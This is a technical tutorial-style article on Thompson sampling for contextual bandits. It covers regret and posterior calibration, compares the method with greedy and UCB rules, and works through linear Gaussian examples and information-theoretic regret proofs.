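# Thompson sampling for contextual bandits: regret guarantees, posterior calibration and the exploration-exploitation trade-off

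## The contextual bandit problem, regret and calibration

In a contextual bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly sees some information, picks one of several options, and observes the reward for that option only. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them can find the one that pays best only by spending money on the others. News sites that pick headlines, shops that set prices and doctors who choose between treatments all face some version of this problem. Thompson sampling is one of the oldest methods for solving it. Thompson proposed it for clinical trials in 1933, but the academic literature largely ignored it until the 2010s, according to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). The algorithm samples one model of the rewards from the current posterior distribution and picks the option with the highest expected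 reward under that model.

Suppose an app sends each user one of K messages a day to prompt a walk. In round t, the algorithm sees a context xₜ, consisting of the user's age, the hour, the weather and whether the user walked yesterday. It picks an action aₜ (often called an "arm"), which here is a message, and then sees a reward rₜ, which is 1 if the user goes for a walk within the hour and 0 if not. It doesn't see how the same user would have responded to a different message. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts this *bandit feedback* with the full feedback an investor gets after buying one stock, since the investor can also see the closing prices of all the others. The context can also restrict the choice of action, for instance when a user has switched off messages about the gym.

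Most of the theory assumes that each context-action pair has a fixed mean reward μ(x, a) and that individual rewards vary independently around it. An action's mean reward can therefore change over time only if the context changes. If users tire of a message, for example, the features must include the number of times they have seen it, or the assumption fails.

Bandit feedback creates a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Suppose there are two messages, A and B, and A has done well so far. Sending A again exploits the existing data, while sending B explores, which gives information about B but may lose a walk or two if B is worse. An algorithm that never sends B cannot discover that B is better, because it observes rewards only for the messages it sends. There would be no trade-off if it observed every message's reward, because it could then act on its best current estimate without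 losing information.

Contexts make this harder. Say A gets 60% of new users walking and B gets 50%, while for long-standing users the figures are the other way round, so neither message is best for everyone. Running a separate bandit algorithm for each kind of user works well with two kinds, but twenty yes-or-no features give over a million kinds, most of which will rarely come up twice. Practical methods therefore assume some structure, usually a linear model in which the mean reward is a weighted sum of features of the context and the action, with d unknown weights. The app can then use one user's response to learn about other users who share some of the same features.

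### Regret

Regret is the expected reward that an algorithm gives up, over a horizon of T rounds, against always taking the best action for each context:

R(T) = E[ Σₜ ( maxₐ μ(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ) ], summing over t = 1, …, T.

The formula uses mean rewards, so the best message adds no regret even when it happens to fail. Some work, including Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), measures regret against the best rule in a stated class of rules. If the class is poor, this regret can be low even when many walks are lost.

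In the example, the two messages differ by 0.1 expected walks for every user. Choosing by coin toss for 10,000 rounds picks the worse message about 5,000 times and loses about 500 walks. If half the users are new, an app that ignores the context and always sends A also loses about 500, all among long-standing users. The benchmark for a good algorithm's regret is √(KT), which is about 141 for two messages and 10,000 rounds.

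The coin toss and the fixed message both have linear regret, so their total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. With K = 2, a regret of √(KT) is an average loss of 0.014 walks per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.0014 after a million.

Theorists state such results up to constants. In Zhu's notation, f = O(g) means that f never exceeds some constant times g, and f = Ω(g) means that f never falls below some constant times g. The symbol Õ(g) also omits powers of log T, which can be large at realistic horizons. For example, several standard algorithms have a regret bound of O(√(KT log T)). With K = 2 and T = 10,000, the logarithm raises the bound from 141 to about 430, even without the constant, which is not far below the regret of the coin toss. Such bounds are useful for comparing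 how algorithms' losses grow, but they are a poor guide to how many walks the app will lose this year.

The √(KT) term comes from the number of trials needed to tell messages apart. Distinguishing two messages whose means differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials, and each trial of the worse one adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. This total is small when the gap is large. Regret is also small when the gap is tiny, because it cannot exceed ΔT over T rounds. The worst case is an intermediate gap of around √(K/T), or 0.014 in the example, and Slivkins proves that every algorithm has regret of at least Ω(√(KT)) on some problem of this kind.

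A worst-case bound holds whatever the gaps are, while an instance-dependent bound varies with them. For the same standard algorithms, the instance-dependent bound is O(log T) times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior actions. With a gap of 0.1 and T = 10,000, log T divided by Δ is about 92, which is better than the worst-case figure of 141. With a gap of 0.001 it is more than 9,000, which is useless because always sending the worse message would lose only 10 walks.

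Regret also depends on the environment, meaning the true mean rewards, which are unknown. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, distinguish two kinds of regret by what the expectation covers. Frequentist regret fixes one environment and averages only over chance in the rewards and in the algorithm's own random choices. Bayesian regret also averages over environments drawn from a prior distribution. A frequentist bound that holds for every environment in a class also holds for any average over that class, but a bound on the average need not hold in each environment. For example, an algorithm that loses 50 walks in 99 out of 100 equally likely environments and 1,000 in the other loses only about 60 on average.

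The two measures can behave differently even for a single algorithm. Russo and colleagues simulated three actions with success rates fixed at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then with rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing at random loses an average of 0.1 per round with the fixed rates and 0.25 with the drawn ones. Regret with the fixed rates was generally lower early on and higher later, because mistakes lose less reward when the rates are close but take longer to detect.

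The regret discussed so far is cumulative regret, the reward lost during learning. Simple regret measures how much less reward per round the final policy, the learned rule from contexts to actions, earns than the best policy. *Simple Regret Minimization for Contextual Bandits* (2018) brought this measure into the contextual setting, and *Proportional Response* (2023) treats simple and cumulative regret as separate objectives. They are connected, because when users come from a fixed population, the policy used in a randomly chosen past round has expected simple regret R(T)/T.

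That conversion needs the task to stay the same. *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (2024) reports simulations in which the task changes, on problems built to bring out the conflict between cumulative and simple regret. In one of them, the learner is first compared only with policies that ignore the context, and then has to supply a policy that uses it. A standard exploration algorithm's average cumulative regret fell towards zero in the first task, but its simple regret in the second never improved. When the experimenters mixed in 10% random choices, the average cumulative regret stopped falling and the simple regret went to zero. Anyone who wants to reuse the data later therefore has a reason to explore more than is best for cumulative regret.

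### Rival rules

*Greedy* takes the action with the highest estimated reward and never explores on purpose, so it can settle permanently on a worse action. For example, suppose message A works for 60% of new users and message B for 50%, and greedy starts with one trial of each. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's always stays above 0, so greedy never sends A to a new user again.

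*Epsilon-greedy* takes a random action some fraction ε of the time and the greedy action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and two messages whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, exploration sends the worse message in one round in twenty, which loses 50 walks in 10,000 rounds and 5,000 in a million. Regret therefore still grows linearly, but shrinking ε at a suitable rate reduces it to roughly T^(2/3).

*Upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rules take the action with the highest plausible reward, which is the estimated reward plus a margin that shrinks as the action is tried more often. In the basic version, UCB1, the margin after n trials is √(2 log T / n). For linear rewards, LinUCB builds a region of plausible weights and scores each action by the highest reward that any weights in the region predict for it.

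Russo and colleagues give an example that shows how greedy, epsilon-greedy and UCB1 differ. An agent has tried the first action 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400, and the third only five times with two. Greedy keeps taking the first action, probably forever. Epsilon-greedy splits its random trials evenly, so the second action gets as many as the third, although there is almost no chance that the second is best. With T = 10,000, UCB1 scores the three actions at about 0.74, 0.54 and 2.32, so it tries the third.

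*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that the greedy algorithm fails with substantial probability even after many initial samples, and *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that any fixed amount of exploration, followed by greedy play, has linear regret on some problem. These results concern problems without contexts, or the worst problem in a class, so they do not rule greedy out for contextual problems. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determined exactly when greedy has linear regret, for any finite set of candidate reward functions. Without contexts, it fails on almost all instances of the common structures, but with contexts it can succeed or fail. If rewards are linear and the contexts are diverse enough, greedy succeeds, because different users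 make different actions look best and the algorithm explores by accident. Even where it fails, the probability of getting stuck may be very small. A contextual experiment that does not include greedy in the comparison therefore shows little about the value of exploring.

### Priors, posteriors and calibration

Thompson sampling needs a full probability distribution over reward models, whereas UCB rules need only a margin. The prior is this distribution before any data, and the posterior is the distribution after Bayes' rule has updated it on the rewards so far. For yes-or-no rewards and a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the posterior for an action's success rate is a beta distribution with parameters "successes plus one" and "failures plus one". In the three-action example, the first action's posterior has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.015, and the third's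 has a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

Those standard deviations measure uncertainty about the mean reward, not noise in single rewards. Machine-learning papers often call these *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty, respectively. After 1,000 trials the agent knows the first action's rate to within a few hundredths, but the next outcome is still a 60–40 gamble, with a standard deviation of 0.49. A hundred thousand trials would shrink the 0.015 to 0.0015 and leave the 0.49 unchanged. Only uncertainty about the mean is a reason to explore. An algorithm that also explored because of noise would keep testing a message with variable rewards indefinitely, even after its mean was well known.

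A posterior is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, distinguish two kinds of calibration, which parallel the two kinds of regret. Bayesian calibration averages over true values drawn from the prior and over the data that each would generate. Frequentist calibration fixes one true value and averages over the data alone. An exact posterior is automatically calibrated in the Bayesian sense if the prior and the model are right. It need not be calibrated in the frequentist sense, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value.

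Coverage at a particular true value can differ greatly from coverage averaged over the prior. Suppose a quantity has a standard normal prior and is measured once with normal noise of variance 1. The posterior is normal, with half the measurement as its mean and a variance of ½, and its 90% interval covers the truth 90% of the time on average over the prior. Coverage is 98% if the true value is 0, the centre of the prior, but 63% if it is 2. A proof about Bayesian regret can use the average coverage, but a proof about frequentist regret must also hold when the true value is 2.

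For all but simple models, the posterior is an approximation, which may be narrower or wider than the exact posterior. The standard check is simulation-based calibration, which repeatedly draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, computes the approximate posterior, and records the true value's rank among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, all ranks should be equally likely, and a pile-up at the extremes means that the approximate posterior is too narrow. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) builds on this check to correct such posteriors.

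The check simulates from the assumed model, so it tests only the computation, as *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) makes explicit. A perfect score means little if real users do not behave as the model assumes. Calibration also does not require learning anything. Bürkner and colleagues point out that the prior itself, with no data, passes the test on the model's parameters, which is why they also ask for sharpness, meaning intervals as small as calibration allows. If the prior treats messages A and B alike, an app that always chose between them by drawing from that prior would be perfectly calibrated in this sense, but would lose the same 500 walks as the coin toss.

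## How Thompson sampling chooses an action

In each round, Thompson sampling observes the context, draws one model of the rewards at random from its posterior, takes the action with the highest expected reward under that model, and updates the posterior on the reward it receives. The greedy algorithm does the same but uses the posterior mean instead of a random draw. In the walking app, one draw might put message B's success rate for new users at 0.63 and A's at 0.58, so the new user gets B. The algorithm then updates its posterior for B on that user's response and draws a new model for the next user.

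Russo and colleagues handle contexts by treating each pair of a context and an action as a single action, and letting the algorithm choose only among pairs that contain the context it has just observed. In their example, a commuter hears the weather report before picking a route, so each pair combines a weather condition with a route, and the algorithm considers only the pairs that match the report. One posterior covers all contexts, so data from a rainy evening can change the choice on a dry morning.

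William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, studied how to divide patients between treatments while the evidence was still limited. *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (Thompson, 1933) gave methods for small samples, and *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) put the allocation rule in general form. If P is the probability that treatment 1 is better, doctors should give it to a share f(P) of patients, where f rises with P. Thompson wanted to avoid using both treatments equally up to some point and then dropping one entirely. According to Jacko (2018), the 1933 work covered two treatments, with a beta distribution for the belief about each success rate, and the 1935 work extended the method to more than two treatments.

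Agrawal and Goyal (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, list independent rediscoveries of Thompson sampling in reinforcement learning by Wyatt in 1997, Strens in 2000, and Ortega and Braun in 2010. Experiments revived interest in Thompson sampling. In 2010 Scott published favourable comparisons with other methods, and Graepel and colleagues used the algorithm to predict clicks on search ads. Chapelle and Li published experiments on advertising and news in 2011.

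### Probability matching

Setting f(P) = P in Thompson's rule gives the modern algorithm, which takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. This property is called probability matching. The algorithm doesn't have to calculate these probabilities, because it draws one model at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best under that model. If the models in which action A is best have a total posterior probability of 30%, the algorithm takes A 30% of the time.

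In Russo and colleagues' three-action example, Thompson sampling chooses the actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The 0.18 is the posterior probability that the third action, which has had only five trials, is better than the first. If the third action kept succeeding 40% of the time, its probability of being chosen would fall to about 0.002 after 50 trials.

*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows why a rule that looks only at the posterior has to choose at random. Suppose one action has a known success rate of 1/2, and the other's is 3/4 with posterior probability p and 1/4 otherwise. If a deterministic rule takes the known action at some value of p, it learns nothing, so p stays the same and the rule takes the known action forever, even if the other one is better. If it instead takes the unknown action at every value of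 p above zero, it never stops taking it, even when its success rate is 1/4. Either way, regret grows linearly from some starting value of p. Thompson sampling takes the unknown action with probability p, which moves towards 0 or 1 as the results come in.

### The linear Gaussian case

In linear Thompson sampling, the mean reward of an action with feature vector x is xᵀw, where w is a vector of d unknown weights. Assume that the noise is normal with variance σ² and that the current posterior for w is normal with mean m and covariance Σ. After the algorithm takes action x and receives reward r, the posterior is still normal, and its new covariance and mean are

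Σ′ = (Σ⁻¹ + x xᵀ/σ²)⁻¹ and m′ = Σ′ (Σ⁻¹ m + x r/σ²).

The inverse covariance measures how precisely the data determine the weights in each direction, and every observation increases it in the direction of x. The reward r appears only in the formula for the mean, so a failure and a success reduce the uncertainty by the same amount.

Take two weights, a prior with mean (0, 0) and covariance equal to the identity matrix, and a noise variance of 1. The algorithm takes action (1, 0) and gets a reward of 1. Then

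Σ′⁻¹ = [1 0; 0 1] + [1 0; 0 0] = [2 0; 0 1], so Σ′ = [0.5 0; 0 1],

m′ = Σ′ (1, 0)ᵀ = (0.5, 0).

The first weight now has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. The second still has its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, because the action gave no information about it.

In the next round the algorithm chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean rewards are the weights w₁ and w₂. It takes the second action if the draw has w₂ > w₁. The difference w₂ − w₁ is normal with mean −0.5 and variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so its standard deviation is 1.225. The probability of taking the second action is therefore Φ(−0.5/1.225) = Φ(−0.41) = 0.34, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

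Multiplying the posterior's standard deviations by a constant before sampling changes the denominator and nothing else:

| Posterior standard deviations | Standard deviation of w₂ − w₁ | z | Probability of taking the second action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| divided by 3 | 0.408 | −1.22 | 0.11 |
| unchanged | 1.225 | −0.41 | 0.34 |
| multiplied by 3 | 3.674 | −0.14 | 0.45 |

Thompson sampling acts almost greedily when its sampling distribution is very narrow and almost at random when it is very wide. Agrawal and Goyal widen the distribution by a factor that grows with the dimension and the horizon, because their proof for a fixed environment requires it.

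If the posterior is right, unmodified Thompson sampling takes the worse action with probability 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.45, while greedy selection does so with probability 0.34. Probability matching is therefore more likely to make a mistake in the current round, in exchange for data on the second action.

Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading of Thompson sampling, in which the algorithm draws simulated rewards instead of weights. Suppose there is enough data to determine the weights of two actions almost exactly, at 0.5 and 0. Thompson sampling then takes the first action practically every time. An algorithm that drew a simulated reward for each action, with noise variance 1, would still take the second with probability Φ(−0.5/√2) ≈ 0.36.

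### One draw for all the actions

The two weights have been independent in the example so far, but data usually make them correlated. Suppose the second round had instead offered an action (1, 1), which also paid 1. The inverse covariance would become [3 1; 1 2]. Inverting it gives variances of 0.4 and 0.6 and a covariance of −0.2, with a posterior mean of (0.6, 0.2). The second reward depends on the sum of the weights, so draws with a high first weight now tend to have a low second one.

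For this reason the algorithm draws the whole weight vector once per round and scores every action with it. Scoring each action with its own separate draw can work badly when actions share features. Suppose the app can send message A or message B in the evening, and only B mentions the weather. A has features (1, 0) and B has (1, 1). The app has little data on evening messages, so the first weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It has a lot of data on mentioning the weather, so the second weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two weights are independent.

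B is better than A whenever the second weight is positive, which is almost certain. With a shared draw, the evening weight adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, so the app almost always sends B. With separate draws, it doesn't cancel. The difference between the scores then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 0.01) = 1.42, so the app would send A with probability Φ(−0.35) = 0.36. Most of this exploration would come from uncertainty about the evening weight, which doesn't affect whether A or B is better.

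A shared draw also takes little computation. Agrawal and Goyal point out that each round needs one d-dimensional normal sample and one maximization of a linear function over the available actions. When the set of actions is convex, the algorithm can do both steps efficiently, however many actions there are. The UCB-style methods they compare it with have to solve an NP-hard problem in every round, even if the set of actions is a polytope.

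### Clicks and other yes-or-no rewards

A linear model can predict a click probability below 0 or above 1, so for yes-or-no rewards people often use a logistic model, in which the probability of a click is 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀw)). The posterior then has no simple form, so people usually approximate it with a normal distribution. In the Laplace approximation, this distribution is centered on the mode, the weights with the highest posterior density, and its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log density at that point.

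With one weight, a standard normal prior and a single click on an action with x = 1, the posterior mode is 0.40 and the predicted click probability there is p = 0.60. The prior contributes 1 to the curvature and the click contributes p(1 − p) = 0.24, so the approximate variance is 1/1.24 = 0.81. The exact posterior variance is about 0.83, so the approximation is slightly too narrow in this case. The click reduces the variance much less than one reward did in the linear example, where the variance of the first weight fell from 1 to 0.5.

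The rest of the loop hardly changes, because the click probability rises with xᵀw and the action with the highest sampled score therefore also has the highest sampled click probability. Recomputing the mode requires going through all the past data, so the computation grows with every round. Russo and colleagues give an incremental version that takes a single optimization step on each new observation, which keeps the computation per round fixed. They expect the normal approximation to work well when the posterior is smooth and has one sharp peak. On a small three-action problem where they could compare it with exact sampling, the two methods had similar regret.

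### Two built-in limits

Thompson sampling never takes an action that cannot be the best one, even if trying it would provide a lot of information. In Russo and Van Roy's simplest example, an unknown one of K ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. This reward is at most ½, so the extra action is never the best, but trying it once identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never tries it and instead goes through the ordinary actions one at a time. With K = 100, it tries an average of 49.5 losing actions before it finds the winner. UCB rules have the same fault. Similarly, an app that chose actions to get users to go out would never send a questionnaire about their habits, because the questionnaire itself would not get them to go out.

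Russo and Van Roy call that example contrived, but their second one is closer to practical models. Exactly one of d features matters, and an action can test one feature or several with equal weight. If the action tests n features and the right one is among them, the reward is 1/n. Testing half of the remaining candidates at once has the same expected reward as testing one, and finds the right feature in log₂ d rounds, or 10 rounds for 1,024 features. Thompson sampling may need about a thousand rounds because it only tests single features, since the best action for any given right feature uses that feature alone. Russo and Van Roy propose *information-directed sampling*, which chooses the action probabilities that minimize the squared expected regret of the round divided by the information gained about which action is best.

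Thompson sampling also doesn't account for how much time is left. In the two-weight example, greedy's expected reward in the next round is 0.5 and Thompson sampling's is 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33. Giving up 0.17 for a chance to learn about the second action might be worthwhile with a thousand rounds left, but in the last round the information is worthless and Thompson sampling still gives up the same amount. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine with many arms while waiting for friends. If the gambler expects to make fewer plays than there are arms, sticking with the best of the first few arms is better than continuing to explore.

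### Thompson sampling as online optimization

Greedy and UCB rules each maximize a stated quantity, but Thompson introduced his rule without any objective. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, found an objective that it does optimize in each round. Their main result is for two actions without contexts. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the unknown mean rewards, let x be the expected reward of the next round, and let M be the posterior expectation of the larger of θ₁ and θ₂, which is what someone who knew the better action would expect to earn. Thompson sampling chooses its probabilities so that x minimizes

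(M − x)² + νx, where ν = Cov(θ₁ − θ₂, sign(θ₁ − θ₂)).

The first term is the squared expected regret of the round, and minimizing it alone would give the greedy policy. The second term penalizes immediate reward, which shifts some probability towards the action with the lower posterior mean. The penalty rate ν is the covariance between the size of the gap and the identity of the better action. It is large when the posterior leaves it unclear which action is better and a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

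The minimum is at x = M − ν/2. In the two-weight example, M is 0.78 and ν is 0.90, so x = 0.78 − 0.45 = 0.33, the same figure as before.

Qu and colleagues prove that tuning the algorithm by multiplying ν by any constant other than 1 fails for some prior, because the rule commits to one action for good while the other may be better. Suppose that one action is known to have a mean reward of 0, and that the other's mean reward has a posterior mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Thompson sampling takes the uncertain action with probability 0.31. If ν is halved, the minimum moves to x = 0.02, which is higher than the expected reward of either action. The rule therefore takes the known action, learns nothing from it and never switches, despite a 31% chance that the other action is better. Narrowing the posterior doesn't have this effect. With the standard deviation divided by 3, Thompson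 sampling would still take the uncertain action with probability 0.07.

The same form lets Qu and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with a policy derived by dynamic programming. That policy minimizes the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds, which sets an upper bound on the ordinary Bayesian regret. Both policies solve the same one-round problem but with different penalties. The dynamic programming policy's penalty is positive only if the action with the lower mean would also do more to reduce future regret, while Thompson sampling's depends only on uncertainty. If one action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the first is better for both immediate reward and learning, but Thompson sampling chooses the second 42% of the time.

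In simulations with two yes-or-no actions and uniform priors, the derived policy had 30% less cumulative regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. Revising Thompson sampling once to account for its own future squared regret closed about 90% of that gap. Information-directed sampling was almost indistinguishable from the derived policy. The simulations used very short runs and very small problems to keep the calculation feasible, so the 30% is weak evidence about a contextual problem with thousands of rounds. With more than two actions, Thompson sampling gives some probability to every action that might be best, while the derived policy and information-directed sampling never need to mix more than two in a round.

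## Proofs that average over environments drawn from the prior

Most Bayesian regret proofs for Thompson sampling rely on probability matching and assume that the true reward model is drawn from the algorithm's prior.

The simplest proof comes from *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013). In a given round, let the history include the current context and all past contexts, actions and rewards. Let f be the true reward function, A the action the algorithm takes and A* the best action for the current context. The algorithm draws a reward function from the posterior and takes its best action, and f also follows the posterior given the history. A and A* are therefore the best actions for two independent draws from the posterior, so they have the same distribution given the history.

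Now let U(a) be any quantity that depends only on the history and the action a. U(A) and U(A*) have the same expected value, so adding one and subtracting the other doesn't change the expected regret:

E[f(A*) − f(A)] = E[U(A) − f(A)] + E[f(A*) − U(A*)].

In the two-weight example, Thompson sampling took the second action with probability 0.34, and its expected regret in that round was 0.78 − 0.33 = 0.45. If U is 1.5 for the first action and 2 for the second (arbitrary values), its expected value is 1.67 for both A and A*. The first term is then 1.67 − 0.33 = 1.34 and the second is 0.78 − 1.67 = −0.89. They add up to 0.45, as they would for any other choice of U.

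The useful choice is an upper confidence bound. The best action's true reward rarely exceeds its upper bound, so the second term is negative or tiny. The first term is at most about the width of the confidence interval for the action taken. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, state that for mean rewards between 0 and C, the Bayesian regret is at most the expected sum of the widths plus 2CTδ if, with probability 1 − δ, all the intervals hold in every round. Regret can therefore be large only if the algorithm keeps taking actions with uncertain rewards, and each time it does so, the uncertainty shrinks.

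UCB rules have almost the same bound because they take the action with the highest U, so U(A) is at least U(A*). Their regret depends on the U they use, and a loose U makes them explore too much. Thompson sampling doesn't use a U, so the identity holds for every U and the tightest one gives the bound. Russo and Van Roy ran simulations with 10 weights, 100 actions and 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling had an average regret of 97.5, while two UCB rules with margins taken from theory had 198.7 and 339.7. A UCB rule whose margin they tuned for this simulation had lower regret than any of these, at 68.9, but such tuning requires knowing the horizon in advance. The simulated environments came from Thompson sampling's own prior, which is the most favourable case for it.

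### Adding up the widths

With K actions and no contexts, the width of an action's interval after n trials is proportional to √(log T / n). The sum of 1/√n over an action's first n trials is at most 2√n. Trials across all actions add up to T, so the sum over all actions is largest when the trials are split evenly, which gives 2√(KT). With constants, the regret bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)). For K = 10 and T = 10,000 this is about 9,600, which is almost useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000. With contexts, K would have to be the number of context-action pairs.

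A linear model avoids this problem because every observation narrows the intervals of many actions. Suppose that the noise variance is 1, the prior covariance is the identity and no feature vector is longer than 1. If the mean reward of the action taken in a round has posterior variance v, the observation multiplies the determinant of the inverse covariance by 1 + v. In the two-weight example, the first action had v = 1, so the inverse covariance went from the identity to [2 0; 0 1] and its determinant doubled from 1 to 2. The second action, (1, 1), had v = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the inverse covariance became [3 1; 1 2] and its determinant grew by a factor of 2.5, to 5.

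After T rounds this determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d, so the sum of log(1 + v) over all rounds is at most d log(1 + T/d). Since v is never above 1 here, it is at most 1.45 log(1 + v). With ten weights and 10,000 rounds, the variances therefore add up to at most about 100, whatever actions the algorithm takes. The standard deviations then average at most 0.1 per round and add up to at most 1,000.

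A confidence width is a multiple of the standard deviation. With K actions per round, a multiple of order √log(KT) makes all the intervals hold with high probability, and the regret is Õ(√(dT)). With infinitely many actions, the intervals must hold in every direction at once, which requires a multiple of order √(d log T). This gives the standard result for linear Thompson sampling, a Bayesian regret of O(d√T log T), or Õ(d√T). Russo and Van Roy note that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of log T.

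The same argument works with contexts, because the history includes the current one. It also extends to nonlinear models through the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after observing the earlier rewards. For linear models this is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. If exactly one of n actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the eluder dimension is n, because each failure gives almost no information about the remaining actions.

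For logistic models, the resulting bound is O(rd√T log(rT)), where r is the steepest slope of the click-probability curve divided by the shallowest. If click probabilities range from 0.1% to 50%, r is about 250. The bound is therefore not very informative for advertising, where most click probabilities are small.

### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, found a proof that doesn't use confidence intervals. It measures uncertainty about the best action by its entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability that action a is best. H is 0 if the best action is certain and log K if all K actions are equally likely to be best. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in this entropy after the algorithm sees the reward. The *information ratio* is

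Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained about the best action).

In the earlier example, one action has a known success rate of 1/2 and the other has a rate of 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. Thompson sampling chooses each action half the time, so it is wrong half the time. Each mistake loses 1/4, so the expected regret is 0.125. Trying the unknown action gives 0.131 units of information (using natural logarithms), and the algorithm tries it with probability 1/2, so the expected gain is 0.065. The ratio is 0.125²/0.065 = 0.24.

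By definition, the expected regret in a round is √(Γ × information gained). If Γ never exceeds some number G, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the total regret is at most √(G × T × total information gained). The total cannot exceed the entropy that the prior started with, so

Bayesian regret ≤ √(G·H·T).

It remains to find G. Probability matching lets Thompson sampling's expected regret in a round be written as

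Σₐ p(a) × (expected reward of a if a is the best action − expected reward of a).

If the difference in brackets is large, the reward of a is good evidence about whether a is the best action. Pinsker's inequality quantifies this for rewards between 0 and 1. The squared difference is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two reward distributions. Summing over the K actions with Cauchy–Schwarz gives Γ ≤ K/2, so the regret is at most √(K·H·T/2).

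For K = 10, T = 10,000 and a prior under which every action is equally likely to be best, H = ln 10 = 2.30. The bound is √(10 × 2.30 × 10,000 / 2) ≈ 339, or 0.034 per round, compared with 9,600 from the confidence intervals. A more informative prior lowers the bound. If one action has a 90% chance of being best and the other nine share the rest equally, H is 0.54 and the bound is 165. Russo and Van Roy also cite a lower bound of √(KT)/20, which applies to every algorithm on some prior. That is about 16 here, so 339 may be far above the actual regret.

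The information ratio also reflects how much one action reveals about the others. If the algorithm observed every action's reward in each round, the ratio would be at most 1/2 and the bound would fall from 339 to 107. For rewards that are linear in d weights, the ratio is at most d/2, however many actions there are. With 1,000 actions and ten weights, the bound is about 590, compared with 5,900 if the model ignored the features.

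But the entropy grows with the number of actions, and it can be infinite for a continuous choice such as a price. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) addresses this by letting the agent learn only an approximate version of the true parameters, which takes far less information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to continuous action sets. It sorts the possible best actions into groups within which the choice changes the expected reward by at most ε. The regret is then at most εT plus a term that depends only on the entropy of the group containing the best action. Smaller groups reduce the first term and increase the second, and a suitable ε gives O(d√(T log T)) for linear rewards. Neither analysis includes contexts.

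### When the best action changes every round

The information-ratio proof works when there is a single best action to learn about, because the total information is then at most log K. With contexts, the best action can change every round, so when a new user arrives, the algorithm may be as uncertain about the best message as it was before. If each round adds up to log K of new uncertainty, the limit on the total information becomes T log K. The bound √(G·H·T), where H is this limit, then grows in proportion to T, so it doesn't guarantee sublinear regret.

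*Lifting the Information Ratio* (Neu, Papini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the information ratio is misleading. One action always has a high loss, but the exact value of that loss reveals which action is best for the current context. It gives no information about later contexts. In the walking app, taking this action would be like asking each user which message would have worked, instead of sending one. A policy that always took this action would have a small information ratio in every round, but its regret would be linear.

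When contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, one fix is to treat each rule from contexts to actions as a single action. But the entropy of the best rule can be as large as the number of contexts times log K. With twenty yes-or-no features and two messages, this maximum is over 700,000. Even with an information ratio of 1, the bound for 10,000 rounds would then be about 85,000 lost walks.

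Neu and colleagues instead measure the information gained about the model's parameters θ, which stay the same in every round. Their *lifted information ratio* is the squared expected regret in a round divided by the information that the reward provides about θ. The model and the context together determine the best action, so a reward provides at least as much information about θ as about the best action. The lifted ratio is therefore never larger than the original would be, but the total information to be gained is now the entropy of θ, which can be much larger than the entropy of any one best action.

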